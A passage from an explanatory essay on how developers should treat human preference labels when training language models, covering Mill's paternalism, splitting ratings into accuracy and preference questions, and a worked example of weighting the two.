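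Soft paternalists allow interference only when someone may not be acting voluntarily or knowledgeably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If we can't warn him because we don't share a language, a soft paternalist would let us stop him by force. A developer can usually warn the user, so the same reasoning supports showing the user the facts and asking again. If the user still prefers B, a soft paternalist has no reason to overrule them.

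The case for overruling a rater is much stronger when other people will bear the results. Mill held that we may restrict someone's liberty to prevent harm to others who haven't consented to it, as the New World Encyclopedia explains. Suppose a rater prefers a friendly answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine. The rater has a right to enjoy that answer, but not to have a model give it to strangers. A model that learns from this label could endanger someone who never agreed to take that risk.

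This justifies not training the model to prefer the false answer, but it doesn't justify altering the record of what the rater liked. The developer can exclude the label from training or give accuracy more weight. Changing B to A and still calling it the rater's preference would put a false statement in the dataset. The argument is weaker for matters of taste, because a user who gets a curt but accurate answer suffers little harm.

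### Should developers split the task?

Coyne recommends choosing a role according to what would settle the question:

- If the answer doesn't depend on what anyone believes, as with the correct dose of a medicine, raters should supply evidence about the facts.
- If a community's beliefs or values settle it, as with what counts as offensive, they should supply evidence about those.
- If nothing settles it and reasonable people keep disagreeing, either extension or authority may fit. Coyne favours extension for matters of style, partly because companies have an interest in how their products speak, and authority for political controversies.

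A single comparison can raise several of these questions, so Coyne proposes splitting it and designing a separate procedure for each part. For the bread answers, people who can check sources might judge which is accurate. Trained raters could judge which follows the guidelines, and the designers could overrule them. A representative sample of people could say which answer they would rather receive, and the developer would keep the full distribution of their choices. With separate judgments, the developer could also distinguish the baker from a rater who believed B.

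Splitting also helps with the debate over how to handle disagreement. The variety that Xu, Santosh and Plank want to preserve is worth keeping when the question is which answer people would rather receive. But on a factual question, such as whether bread goes stale faster in the fridge, keeping both answers would preserve a mistake. Where a system has to make one decision, they suggest following courts that issue a binding ruling but record the dissenting opinions.

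One of Coyne's own examples may need to be split further, into two questions. He assigns to authority the question of whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. He accepts that who won is a matter of fact, but argues that refusing raises questions of democratic legitimacy. A representative group could reasonably decide whether the chatbot should discuss the election, but it shouldn't decide who won.

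Developers need more raters, labels and computing power to collect separate judgments of each quality. Coyne cites research in which these labels worked better than overall judgments, but better results may not justify the expense in every project. The answers to separate questions also may not be independent. Hosking and colleagues' raters were more likely to call a response factually wrong if it was off-topic, so it may be safer to give each question to different people.

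Splitting a standard into separate qualities also requires a way to combine them. Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness and harmlessness labels separately, and in the harmlessness task raters chose the more harmful response. A reward model trained mainly to judge one quality did much worse than chance on the other. Training on both sets of labels largely solved this problem, particularly for larger models, but someone still had to choose how much of each set to use.

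In the bread example, suppose A scores 1 for accuracy and B scores 0, while 80% of people would rather receive B. If accuracy has weight *w* and popularity has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are:

- A: *w* + 0.2 × (1 − *w*)
- B: 0.8 × (1 − *w*)

A scores higher if the weight *w* is above 0.375. If the weight were lower, the model would learn to prefer the false answer even if every label were correct for its own question. A fixed weight may also be too crude, since accuracy matters more in medical advice than in a tall tale.

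Coyne replies that any method has to weigh these qualities, and that a single overall label just hides the weighting. He suggests using the same three roles to decide who should set the weighting. The designers could choose it, ask raters for evidence about how users make the trade-off, or let a representative group decide.
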